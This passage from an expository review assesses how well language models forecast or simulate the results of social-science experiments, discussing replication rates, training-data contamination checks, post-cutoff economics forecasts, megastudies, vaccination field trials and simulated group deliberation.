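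A second part of the study let students revise their forecasts using either a chatbot based on GPT-4 or ordinary web searches. Median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, a statistically significant improvement, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web searches, which was not significant. The difference between the two improvements was not significant either, so the evidence that the chatbot helped more than a search engine is weak.

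The people who wrote GPT-4's prompt already knew the experiment's results, so they committed to a single prompt, adapted from the survey that the human researchers had answered, to guard against steering the model. They also recommended that future tests collect forecasts before the experiment, when neither the model nor the people prompting it can know the results.

### Replicating published psychology

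In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) chose experiments based on written scenarios, such as an account of a dispute with a manager, from leading psychology and management journals. Participants only have to imagine such a situation, so the team reasoned that a model might be able to do the same. The first version of the study covered 154 experiments and used only GPT-4, which replicated 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one treatment's effect depends on another factor. The later version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models replicated 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions.

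The models replicated about three-quarters of the statistically significant human effects, but they also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which the human participants showed no significant effect. Suppose a researcher simulates 200 ideas, of which 100 work on people and 100 do not. At rates near the middle of the reported ranges, the simulation will give a positive result for about 77 of the ideas that work and, if all the false alarms point in the direction the researcher hoped for, 75 of those that don't. Only about 51% of the positive results will be correct, compared with 50% if the researcher chose ideas at random. By this measure, a significant simulated effect is very weak evidence that people would show one.

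The calculation is rough. A human experiment can miss a small but real effect, so some of the models' apparent false alarms may be correct. A researcher who firmly predicted an effect in one direction could also discard false alarms in the other. Still, significance is a poor criterion for simulated data, because it depends on how much the simulated answers vary. With 500 people in each condition of the shovel experiment and a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 1.5 points is less than one standard error, so it is not significant. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 10, the same difference is more than two standard errors and is significant.

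In *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Tsinghua University's account of the project, Ning Li gives a similar explanation. Li suggests that model responses differ less within groups and more between them because repeated calls to one model essentially go to the same respondent, whereas human participants are distracted by other thoughts.

The models also exaggerated the effects they replicated. Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were about two to three times as large as human ones on the Fisher Z scale, a transformation of the correlation between treatment and outcome. A human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated correlation between 0.38 and 0.54. The reanalysis in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* found that simulated effects were larger than human ones in 68.4% of cases in this archive, clearly more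 often than in the 70 survey experiments.

Differences in units may explain part of the gap between the archives. Homogeneity in the simulated responses inflates Fisher Z values, just as it inflates effects in SD units. Ashokkumar and colleagues measured effects in percentage points of the response scale, which do not depend on how spread out the responses are, so homogeneity cannot explain why GPT-4's forecasts in that study needed shrinking. The simulated averages must have been too far apart.

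Replication rates were significantly lower for experiments on race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University's account, developers' safeguards caused this, and the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the team told them to ignore social norms. If that is right, a better description of the participant would not fix the problem, and it could be worse in a more heavily trained model.

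The way the team prepared the materials also affects how reliable the replication rates are. According to the same account, the researchers gave ChatGPT the original materials and checked whether its conclusions matched the published ones. When it struggled with a familiar human concept or returned identical answers, they added explanations and constraints. Some adaptation is reasonable, since experimenters also rewrite instructions that people misread. But anyone who revises a prompt while knowing the right answer may keep the revisions that produce it, so the rates could overstate how well the method would work on an experiment without a known result.

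### Newer models

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so the results for the 70 experiments may understate what a current model could do. The studies with later models use other experiments, so they only partly show whether newer models do better.

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, to simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. One tested whether people accept more risk when a choice about an epidemic mentions lives lost instead of lives saved. Another varied the number of deaths in a military incident and asked whether the act was deliberate. The third changed which side had proposed an agreement. When participants decided alone, the simulations classified all three effects the same way as the human data. When they decided in groups, the direction matched in five of six comparisons. The effect sizes were often wrong. All three experiments concern biases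 that textbooks describe at length, so the direction of the effects should be unusually easy for a model to predict.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested several models on one behavioral experiment. Some reproduced the directions of the effects and the pattern of interactions, while others exaggerated or distorted the effect sizes. These results are much like those from the older archives and suggest that the choice of model still matters a good deal.

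The best sign of progress in predicting effect sizes comes from direct forecasts. Vivalt found calibration slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for recent models on economics trials, far closer to 1 than the 0.56 for GPT-4's simulations. This difference can't all be credited to newer models, because Vivalt's models made direct forecasts and the trials were different. Running both methods with one current model on the 70 experiments would separate these explanations and cost very little compared with the original surveys.

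### How far an archive's results extend

An archive covers a much wider range than a single experiment, and success across 70 studies by many different researchers is unlikely to be luck. But the archive's effective sample size is smaller than its number of effects, because effects from the same experiment share a topic, a sample and often an outcome. A mistake about the experiment will therefore make several of a model's predictions wrong together. For the 52.9% figure in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points on either side if all 469 effects were independent. The actual margin, which accounts for the grouping, is about 8 points, roughly what 145 independent effects would give.

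The results also apply most directly to experiments like those in the archive, in which Americans read a text and immediately answered questions, often on subjects that had already been written about extensively. A simulation of such an experiment can use nearly everything the participants saw. Bickley expects more difficulty with new issues, fast-moving events and communities that rarely appear in online text. Even a very high average over familiar topics cannot rule that out.

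*This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that matching earlier human results does not by itself validate a simulation where no human result exists. Researchers have to assume that the new experiment resembles the old ones in whatever made the model succeed, and usually nobody knows what that was. They can partly test this assumption by fixing the prompts and the correction factor using some of the past experiments, then forecasting others on different topics without further changes. If accuracy falls sharply on those topics, the overall correlation was a poor guide to new experiments.

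A completed experiment does not test forecasting if the model was trained on its results. All of the experiments that Cui and colleagues used had appeared in journals before the test, so the models may have reproduced some of the effects from papers in their training data.

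## Training-data contamination and tests on later results

A language model could forecast the shovel experiment correctly for three reasons. Its training data might contain a paper reporting that the sentence about the supplier raised fairness ratings by 4 points, or it might contain reports of nearly identical studies, such as the 1986 survey and later variations on it. Or the model might have learned from newspapers, novels and arguments about rent that people generally accept a price increase more readily when it covers a cost.

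Only repeating the recorded result is plainly cheating. Forecasts are useful because they can save the cost of an experiment, and nobody needs a forecast of a published result. A forecaster should, however, use general regularities.

Near-identical studies are harder to classify. An economist would think of the 1986 survey, so a rule against using such knowledge would hold models to a stricter standard than experts. It makes more sense to allow it and interpret good scores carefully. If earlier studies of similar sentences found effects of 3, 4 and 5 points, anyone can forecast 4 by averaging them. A model that forecasts 4 can save researchers a literature search, but its accuracy gives little reason to trust it on an intervention that nobody has studied. *This human study did not involve human subjects* points out that researchers who expect a simulation to work on new scenarios usually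 assume that neither those scenarios nor the ones they tested are in the training data. For experiments with close precedents, a suitable benchmark is therefore the average of the earlier results, not just a forecast of zero effect.

### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a model's score on existing cases is a fair guide to its accuracy. Their condition, which they call "no training leakage", is that a researcher's choice of an item for the test must be unrelated to whether the item was in the training data, or that any link between the two must be unrelated to the size of the model's errors.

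In symbols, let D<sub>r</sub> be 1 if the researcher includes item r in the test and 0 if not. Let T<sub>r</sub> be 1 if the training data contain the item and 0 if not, and let t<sub>r</sub> be its actual value, which the researcher usually doesn't know. The loss ℓ<sub>r</sub> is the penalty for the model's error on that item, such as the squared error. The condition is

E[ Σ<sub>r</sub> D<sub>r</sub> × ( P(T<sub>r</sub> = t<sub>r</sub> | D<sub>r</sub> = 1) / P(T<sub>r</sub> = t<sub>r</sub>) − 1 ) × ℓ<sub>r</sub> ] = 0

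The fraction compares the probability of the item's training status, given that the researcher chose the item, with the overall probability of that status. When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the item adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a model's training data contain the results of 30% of the experiments a researcher cares about. The model's squared error is 1 on those and 9 on the rest, so the true average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6. The researcher takes the test experiments from journals, and the training data contain the results of 80% of these, so the measured average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The fraction is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, for experiments in the training data and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for the others. The expression is therefore 0.3 × (2.67 − 1) × 1 + 0.7 × (0.29 − 1) × 9, or about −4, so the test understates the average squared error by about 4.

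Drawing the test items at random from a complete collection satisfies the condition, since random selection doesn't depend on what a developer put in the training data. But the score then measures the model's error on the whole collection, including results it has memorized. In the example, a random sample would correctly give 6.6, but a researcher planning a new experiment needs to know the error on results outside the training data, which is 9. A test of forecasting therefore has to use results from outside the training data, and researchers have tried several ways to guarantee, or at least check, that it does.

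### Probing a model for known results

The most direct check for contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce a text. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. An exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but failure to produce one proves little, because a model can learn a finding without memorizing the sentence that reports it.

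Researchers can also show the model an experiment's materials and ask for the authors, title or registry number. Results vary widely. In *CogGym* (2026), a collection of published experiments on cognition, open-weight models gave the exact title of the source paper in 0.11% of cases on average, and proprietary models in 3.26%. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested four models on 675 late-stage cancer trials, with the title, registry number and enrolment removed from each description. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from a trial's design, for 69% of the trials, and the least successful model did so for 43%.

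Asking a model whether it recognizes a study is much less useful than asking it to name the study. In Fezzi's test, the models answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials but could name far fewer.

A third kind of probe has the model state the result itself. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and flagged the paper as possibly contaminated if the model's answer came within 0.05 SD of the published effect. But a close answer is suspicious only if it is closer than a good forecaster could manage, and this rule would flag many genuine forecasts. In Vivalt's test, about half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts came within 0.053 SD of results released after its training cutoff.

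Searching the web for a result is easier than probing a model but can miss much of the contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared the two approaches on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Web searches indicated that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, while probing the models' behavior indicated 72.5%. Probes can overcount, and exam questions circulate more widely than most experiments, but a web search that finds nothing is clearly not enough to show that an experiment's results were absent from the training data.

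Even when a model recognizes a study, it may not use the result. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another hoping to get some back, but both failed to reproduce how people play it. One of the two reproduced the results of a classic study of moral judgment without recognizing the study. *CogGym* likewise found no sign that recognition affected how well models matched human data. These findings come from simulations, in which the model answers as a participant. They may not apply to direct forecasts, in which the model is asked for the very number that a paper reports.

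### Changing the experiment

Researchers can also alter a known experiment so that its published result no longer exactly answers the question. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of classic psychology tasks with versions that have the same structure but invented content. If a model shows an effect only in the textbook version, it has probably recognized the experiment and produced the behavior expected of participants. An earlier study of economic games, cited in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), found that models behave more like people in well-known games than in less familiar ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

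Altered versions of a published experiment rule out word-for-word recall, but a model can still draw on near-identical studies because the structure remains. Unless the researcher also runs the new version on people, the comparison assumes that they would respond as they did to the original. Replacing snow shovels with umbrellas probably wouldn't change their responses, but a story about an invented currency on an invented planet could be as hard for people to interpret as for models. If accuracy falls, the researcher can't tell whether the model can no longer use memorized results or the experiment has changed. New human data would resolve this, but collecting it means running a new experiment, which is a better test than altering an old one.

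*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates* argues that contamination should make models look more like people, so a study that finds large differences between them is, if anything, understating those differences. *HumanStudy-Bench* tested four models on altered materials for two of its 12 studies and concluded that recognition did not account for the models' failures. This is a good reason to worry more about contamination in successful tests than in failed ones, but it is not a firm rule, because models can recall results incorrectly. Of the cancer trials that a model recalled as having stopped early, between 30% (for Claude) and 53% (for DeepSeek) had run to completion.

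### Comparing older and newer studies

In their 2024 working paper, Hewitt and colleagues split their archive into studies that had appeared before GPT-4's training cutoff and studies that had not. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.74 for the published studies and 0.90 for the unpublished ones. If GPT-4 had relied heavily on memorized results, the correlation should have been higher for the published studies, so this is evidence that memory was not the main source of its accuracy.

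The higher correlation for the unpublished studies does not show that memory played no part, because the two groups contain different experiments and correlations depend on how widely the true effects vary. If each forecast equals the true effect plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation will be 0.90 when the true effects have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and 0.74 when it is about 2.2. The unpublished studies could have scored higher because their effects varied more, even if memory improved the forecasts for the published ones. Researchers may also have described some of the unpublished findings in a talk or an abstract.

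Fezzi's test on cancer trials shows how a comparison by date can mislead. Claude predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 0.5 is chance. When Fezzi grouped the trials by the year their results appeared in the registry, Claude's score fell only from 0.915 in the oldest group to 0.886 in the newest. Memory could have helped in every group, because all the trials had reached their main completion dates before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of the trials even in the newest group.

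A better comparison uses trials whose status became final after the cutoff. On 136 of these, GPT-5.5 scored 0.647, compared with 0.844 on the older trials. It may have scored lower because it could no longer draw on known outcomes, or because the newer trials were harder to predict.

Comparing models with different cutoffs helps separate these explanations. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on the 93 trials that became final between GPT-5.5's cutoff and July 2026, most or all of which only Claude could have seen. It was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on 43 later trials that neither model could have seen. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain the lead, but the 0.24 is a rough estimate because only 9 of the 43 later trials had stopped early.

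*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* also compares model versions from the same developers with training cutoffs before and after a survey's publication. Unlike a comparison of old and new studies, this holds the questions fixed. But newer versions are usually better in general, so a lack of improvement after publication is more informative than an improvement, which could come from either contamination or greater general ability.

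### Private data and instructions to ignore the future

Unpublished data should not be in any training set. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers (CFOs) of particular companies and predict how optimistic they would be about the American economy. They compared the predictions with 6,075 answers the real CFOs gave to a quarterly survey from 2002 to 2025. The survey's organisers never release individual answers, and Duke University's contract with OpenAI keeps submitted data out of training. Graham and colleagues conclude that their test meets the no-leakage condition.

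That argument is convincing for the individual answers, but the organisers publish quarterly reports, so the training data may show how CFOs in general felt in a given quarter. The model could also search the web during the test, though it was instructed to use nothing later than the survey date. The problem is worse for experiments, where keeping participants' answers private does not help if a paper reports the treatment effect.

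Telling a model to ignore later information is a weak safeguard. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard everything after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330 descriptions exactly, compared with 344 without the instruction. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Exact completion is an imperfect test of whether the model follows the instruction, because a bill's description may already exist when the bill is introduced, and reproducing it may not violate the instruction. But it does show that the model can still reproduce text it has memorized.

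Later information can also appear directly in a model's forecasts. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, was prompted to predict future risks from company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. Its predictions mentioned Covid-19 in over 25% of cases.

Graham and colleagues report a more encouraging sign. When they set the information cutoff at 14 February 2020, GPT-5.4 predicted no fall in optimism, which fits the little warning real CFOs had of the pandemic. But this was only one quarter, and where possible the researchers also gave the model up to 12 of each CFO's earlier scores and told it to treat them as a strong guide. That would have kept the predictions near their previous level anyway.

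### Cutoff dates

A training cutoff protects best against contamination when the model's weights are public. If a result first appears after the developer released the weights, the training data cannot contain it, so P(T<sub>r</sub> = 1) is zero. For this reason, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) chose fixed open models with documented cutoffs in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, where they predicted wages, smoking and other answers in an American household survey.

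Contamination is harder to rule out for closed models, because their developers do not disclose the training data and may keep adjusting the model. Fezzi found that Google had put a newer model behind the same identifier between two rounds of data collection. Stated cutoff dates can also be vague or missing. Google gives March 2026 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash but notes that coverage of some domains may end in January 2025, and DeepSeek states no cutoff for the model that Fezzi tested. Leaving a gap of several months between the cutoff and the first test result guards against some of these problems, but it means using a smaller sample or an older model.

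A researcher needs to know when a result first became public, and that date is often just as uncertain. Economists commonly present findings for a year or more before they release a paper, so a working paper from June 2026 may report something that an audience heard in 2024.

Study descriptions can also reveal results. The registry that Fezzi used replaces a trial's planned enrolment with the number of patients who enrolled, which tends to be low if the trial stopped early. By itself, the ratio of actual to planned enrolment predicted completion with an AUC of 0.755. Researchers can also revise the registration of a behavioral experiment after collecting data. Ideally, the forecaster should receive the version that was public before the study began.

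### Forecasting economics trials before their results

In an early study, Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. Vivalt (2026) reports much more favorable results for recent models, and was more careful than most researchers about what those models could have known.

Vivalt started from public registrations and analysis plans for economics studies, nearly all randomized experiments, and looked for papers whose findings first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 met the requirements. Claude Opus 5 drafted forecasting questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, without access to the papers. This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no unique counterpart among the reported results. After Vivalt matched questions to results, converted the effects to SD units and removed poor matches, 1,459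 questions from 36 papers remained. Decisions about which matches to keep did not use the forecasts, so they could not favor questions that a model had answered well.

Besides checking each paper's date, Vivalt looked for earlier disclosure of its findings in companion papers, conference programs, seminar abstracts, authors' websites and the media, and excluded the whole paper if even one outcome had become public too early. One excluded study, *Winning Is Contagious*, had appeared in a seminar abstract under a different title. For another, a preprint had already reported the results of one of several treatments.

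The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers but some for papers that Vivalt had excluded. This difference makes the check more credible than the self-reports in Fezzi's study, where the models reported recognizing almost everything. Even so, a model's failure to report a result is weak evidence that the result was absent from the training data.

The table gives mean squared errors in squared SD units, with each paper weighted equally. Vivalt tested each model only on results released after that model's reported cutoff.

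| | Reported cutoff | Results from January 2026 (36 papers) | Results from May 2026 (21 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | – | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | – | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | – | 0.021 |
| Always predict zero | – | 0.086 | 0.040 |
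| Mean of the other papers | – | 0.074 | 0.035 |

On the 862 questions from May onward, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD and a mean absolute error of 0.098 SD. Its mean squared error was 47% lower than always predicting zero would give and 39% lower than predicting the other papers' mean would give. The other papers' mean may have an advantage as a benchmark because it uses results that nobody had when the forecasts would have been useful.

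The older models provide some of the best evidence against contamination. GPT-5.1 beat both benchmarks even though its training data ended more than a year before the first results in the sample. On the results from May onward, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, although its training data ended about eight months earlier. If the newest models were accurate because they had trained on results leaked shortly before publication, the older models should have done much worse. The comparison cannot rule out older leaks, because some of the trials began in 2020 or earlier. An author could, for example, have mentioned a finding in 2023 in a place that Vivalt's searches did not cover.

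Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, because leaked results should produce unusually small errors. With nearly half of the papers removed, every model still had a smaller error than the mean of the remaining papers. This test is demanding in that it also discards forecasts that were good for legitimate reasons, but it is less suited to catching a partial leak. If a talk revealed a study's headline result but none of its subgroup effects, the paper's average error might look ordinary. A few papers with large errors also dominate the averages, although omitting any single paper left GPT-6 Astra's error between 0.018 and 0.022.

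Some plans included pilot results that the models could use. The plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions reported pilot differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. That study and one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, whose plan also included pilot findings, account for 594 of the 862 questions from May onward. Using pilot data is legitimate, since a human expert would use them too, but they make forecasting easier.

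Vivalt therefore repeated the analysis without papers whose plans contained pilot findings or hypothetical results, and without two papers whose plans had included statistics from the main study before Vivalt removed them. This left 235 questions from 16 papers in the May sample. GPT-6 Astra's error rose to 0.025, but the benchmark errors also rose, to 0.049 for predicting zero and 0.042 for predicting the other papers' mean. GPT-6 Astra's error was about 40% lower than that of the other papers' mean, almost the same advantage as in the full May sample.

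The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, with a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.1 was the only model for which Vivalt could reject the hypothesis that its 80% ranges had the right coverage.

None of this shows how much the models add to what near-identical studies would predict. Vivalt examined this using an older collection of development research covering 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study from the others on the same combination gave a mean squared error of 0.095. Because effects in that collection were larger, Vivalt rescaled them to match the May sample, which reduced the error to 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the two errors come from different sets of studies. The models seem likely to do better than an average of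 close precedents, but the evidence is only suggestive.

The sample also favors studies that are easy to forecast. Vivalt chose registrations with detailed descriptions, and only about a tenth of the original questions remained after matching. Researchers who plan carefully enough to write a long protocol may also choose interventions with more predictable effects. The accuracy figures may therefore be too optimistic for vague proposals that don't yet have a full plan, which is the stage when a forecast might be most useful.

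### Experts and sealed forecasts

No published test yet seems to have both results from after the models' training cutoffs and expert forecasts of the same experiments. Vivalt had no human forecasts of the same questions. Lippert and colleagues had 119 expert forecasters but ran GPT-4 when the team already knew the results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 simulation studies. Only one of those studies, the 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios, and those people were not experts.

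The safest design is a sealed forecast, which the researcher deposits before anyone has collected the data. The training cutoff then hardly matters, because there is no result to leak. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a survey version, in which GPT-4 predicted responses to newly written questionnaires before anyone had filled them in. For experiments, the deposit should include the exact model version, the prompts and any correction factor, so that nobody can choose among several forecasts after seeing the result.

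The drawback is that a field trial can take years, and the model that made the forecast may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers a quicker route because it already holds dated expert forecasts for studies that have yet to report, which spares researchers the hardest part, persuading busy economists to make forecasts. A researcher could wait for those results, then give the same questions to models with training cutoffs before the results were first disclosed. The researcher would need to give the models the same study descriptions the experts saw, and to search for early talks and abstracts, as Vivalt did.

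## Field experiments, megastudies and online A/B tests

Survey experiments measure what participants say about something they have read, while field experiments measure what people do in their ordinary lives, such as whether they get vaccinated or buy a snow shovel. These actions depend partly on things a questionnaire leaves out, like the distance to a clinic or whether someone opens a message, so a model that simulates attitudes well may still predict actions badly.

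The forecaster's task is often different too. A health service that tests ten reminder messages has already thrown out the ones it expected to fail. It wants to know which of the ten works best, and the differences between them may be very small.

### Megastudies

Megastudies pose this problem because they test many treatments on a single outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues' 2026 paper includes 15 megastudies, with 606 effects in total. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with these effects than with those in the 70 survey experiments, but about as strongly as experts' pooled forecasts did.

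The 2024 version of the study covered nine megastudies and 346 effects. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation with the results of 0.47 for survey megastudies and 0.27 for field megastudies, so they accounted for about 22% and 7% of the variation in effects, respectively. Where experts had forecast the same effects, the correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for the experts. GPT-4's lead may not mean much, since it comes from nine megastudies at most. The published paper, which covers 15 megastudies, describes GPT-4 and the experts as comparable.

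Correlations can fall this far even if the forecaster is no less skilled. Suppose each forecast equals the true effect plus a forecasting error, and each measured effect equals the true effect plus a sampling error, with the errors unrelated to each other and to the true effects. If σ<sub>T</sub>, σ<sub>F</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> are the standard deviations of the true effects, the forecasting errors and the sampling errors, the correlation is

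r = σ<sub>T</sub>² / √[(σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>F</sub>²)(σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²)]

The table applies this to two invented cases, in percentage points. Only the spread of the true effects differs between them.

| | True effects (SD) | Forecasting error (SD) | Sampling error (SD) | Correlation | Correlation of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied survey experiments | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
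| One megastudy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The forecaster's typical error is 2 points in both cases. In the megastudy, that error is large compared with the differences between treatments, and the correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.32. Correcting for sampling error raises the megastudy correlation only to 0.45, so most of the drop would remain even with larger samples. Experts' correlations also depend on how large their errors are compared with the differences between treatments.

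Treatment designers probably make forecasting even harder for experts by submitting the interventions they think will work, which removes many of the differences an expert could have foreseen. The remaining differences are largely ones that expert judgment did not predict, and a model that learned from the same literature may be no better at predicting them.

A weak correlation can still be useful. Suppose a field megastudy has ten treatments, the measured effects are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the correlation of 0.27 holds among them. The treatment with the highest forecast will, on average, beat the mean of the ten by 0.27 × 1.54, or about 0.4 points, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. If all ten treatments cost the same to deliver, choosing that one improves the expected result at no extra cost,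 but the forecasts are too weak to justify dropping the other nine from the experiment.

### Published field experiments

The broadest test on field experiments gives a much more favorable figure. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) uses 276 experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, school incentives and health insurance. Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's setting and conclusions from the paper. For every conclusion, it also wrote two alternatives, one reversing the direction and one stating that there was no relationship. OpenAI's GPT models then received the setting and the three options in random order and chose one, 20 times for each conclusion.

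GPT-4o chose correctly on 78% of 1,261 conclusions when instructed to first name the factors that should decide the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was correct on 68% with the same instructions.

The 33% expected from random guessing is too easy a benchmark. Journals mostly publish studies that found an effect, so "no relationship" is probably seldom the right answer, and a guesser who rules it out would be right about 50% of the time. Always picking the result that the intervention's designers hoped for should do better still. Without that rule's score for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 78% reflects insight into behavior.

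The format also gives the model information that a researcher planning an experiment would not have. The descriptions come from finished papers, and the three options already show which outcomes are worth mentioning. The test covers only the direction of an effect, and Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from 86 conclusions that stated an effect size. Choosing between "job training raises income" and "job training lowers income" is much easier than ranking five training programs.

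GPT-4o gave 20 answers for each conclusion. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and almost never on 18%, so it was wrong on about one in five of those where its answers were consistently right or consistently wrong. Asking the same model again does little to expose such errors, and accuracy hardly changed with the number of repeats.

Chen and colleagues link the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is thin. The topic and tone of a conclusion explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model and prompt. For the most accurate combination of model and prompt, these variables were not jointly significant. A researcher therefore can't use the topic to tell in advance whether a forecast belongs to the 71% or the 18%.

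Contamination is also a concern, because most of the papers had been public for years. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, and it did best on papers from 2024, which is mildly reassuring. But many of the 2024 results may have been online earlier as working papers.

### Two vaccination trials

An average over hundreds of experiments is a poor guide to whether a model will be right about the next one. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) studied two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Researchers in both trials had checked vaccination against administrative records. The models read a description of the trial, one participant's profile and the treatment that person received, then gave a probability that the person would get vaccinated.

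Batistoni and colleagues scored the forecasts against the 60% of each trial that they had set aside. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, and four other treatments had effects between −2.1 and 0.8 points. In Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points and a larger one by 11.2, while a health message lowered it by 3.2. Only the effects of the Swedish payment and the smaller Ghanaian payment were statistically distinguishable from zero.

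The open-weight models predicted poorly without data from the trials themselves. As released, their predicted vaccination rates for some groups were off by as much as 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. Extra training on related trials and surveys removed the largest errors, but the four models then estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Two forecasts looked better than they probably were. OLMo 2 7B, a small open-weight model, came close to the Swedish effects only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every group, so its predicted effects were near zero. GPT-4o estimated the payment effect at 4.2 points, which matches the published paper rather than the 4.7 points in the part of the data used for the test. It may have memorized the published figure, but the two numbers are too close to tell.

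Even in trials of this size, a forecaster who knew the true effects might score no better than one who always predicted zero. With 4,972 Swedish participants in the scored sample, sampling error alone could produce a root mean squared error of up to 3.5 points over the five effects, while always predicting zero gave an error of 2.3. In Ghana, where the scored sample had 1,350 participants in 137 villages, the corresponding figures were 14.3 and 10.2. The models trained on related studies did clearly worse than predicting zero in Sweden, with errors of 8.0 to 19.1 points.

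Vivalt found that models beat a forecast of zero on economics trials. The two results don't conflict, because Vivalt used newer models, asked them directly for each effect and averaged over many papers, so chance errors in any one trial mattered less. Direct forecasts from a current model for these same two trials would show how much the method matters, though contamination would now be a serious problem. Vivalt's errors are also for the size of effects across papers, not the ranking of rival treatments within one trial.

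### Decisions made in groups

In the Ghanaian trial, vaccination varied far more between villages than within them. Neighbors may have influenced one another or simply shared a clinic. A model that simulates one participant at a time cannot show such influence, but researchers can let simulated participants talk to each other, as Zhu and colleagues did in their foreign-policy experiments.

Joshua Kertzer and colleagues had published the human versions in 2022. In these, 760 people decided alone, 1,658 deliberated in 406 groups of equals, and 1,555 took part in 365 groups where advisers spoke to a leader, who then decided. Zhu and colleagues replaced each group member with a GPT-4o agent, given a profile from the original survey and instructions for its role. In every round, each agent read the group's chat history and either posted a message or passed. At the end, each agent privately recorded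 a decision. The group's choice was the median decision in groups of equals and the leader's decision in the others.

The direction of the effect matched in five of the six group comparisons, but only four matched when statistical significance was also taken into account. One mismatch was in the experiment on a military incident, where a higher death toll made human groups of equals more likely to think the act was deliberate but had no clear effect on the simulated groups. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the agents focused on the phrase "without further information" in the scenario and called for more facts. The other mismatch concerned who had proposed an agreement, which clearly affected the simulated groups with leaders but not the human ones.

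Kertzer and colleagues had found that discussion did not significantly reduce individuals' biases. A forecaster who assumed that groups would respond as individuals had would also have classified at least four of the six effects correctly, which makes the simulations' four out of six less impressive. Unlike the simulations, that rule requires human data on individuals, but researchers planning a group experiment will often have such data. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the simulations with expert forecasts, so these results can't show whether an expert would have done better.

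The simulated discussions also left different amounts of disagreement than the real ones. When the choice concerned an epidemic, members of simulated groups with leaders disagreed slightly more than people did (average within-group variance of 0.178 against 0.142). In the other two experiments, they agreed more than people did.

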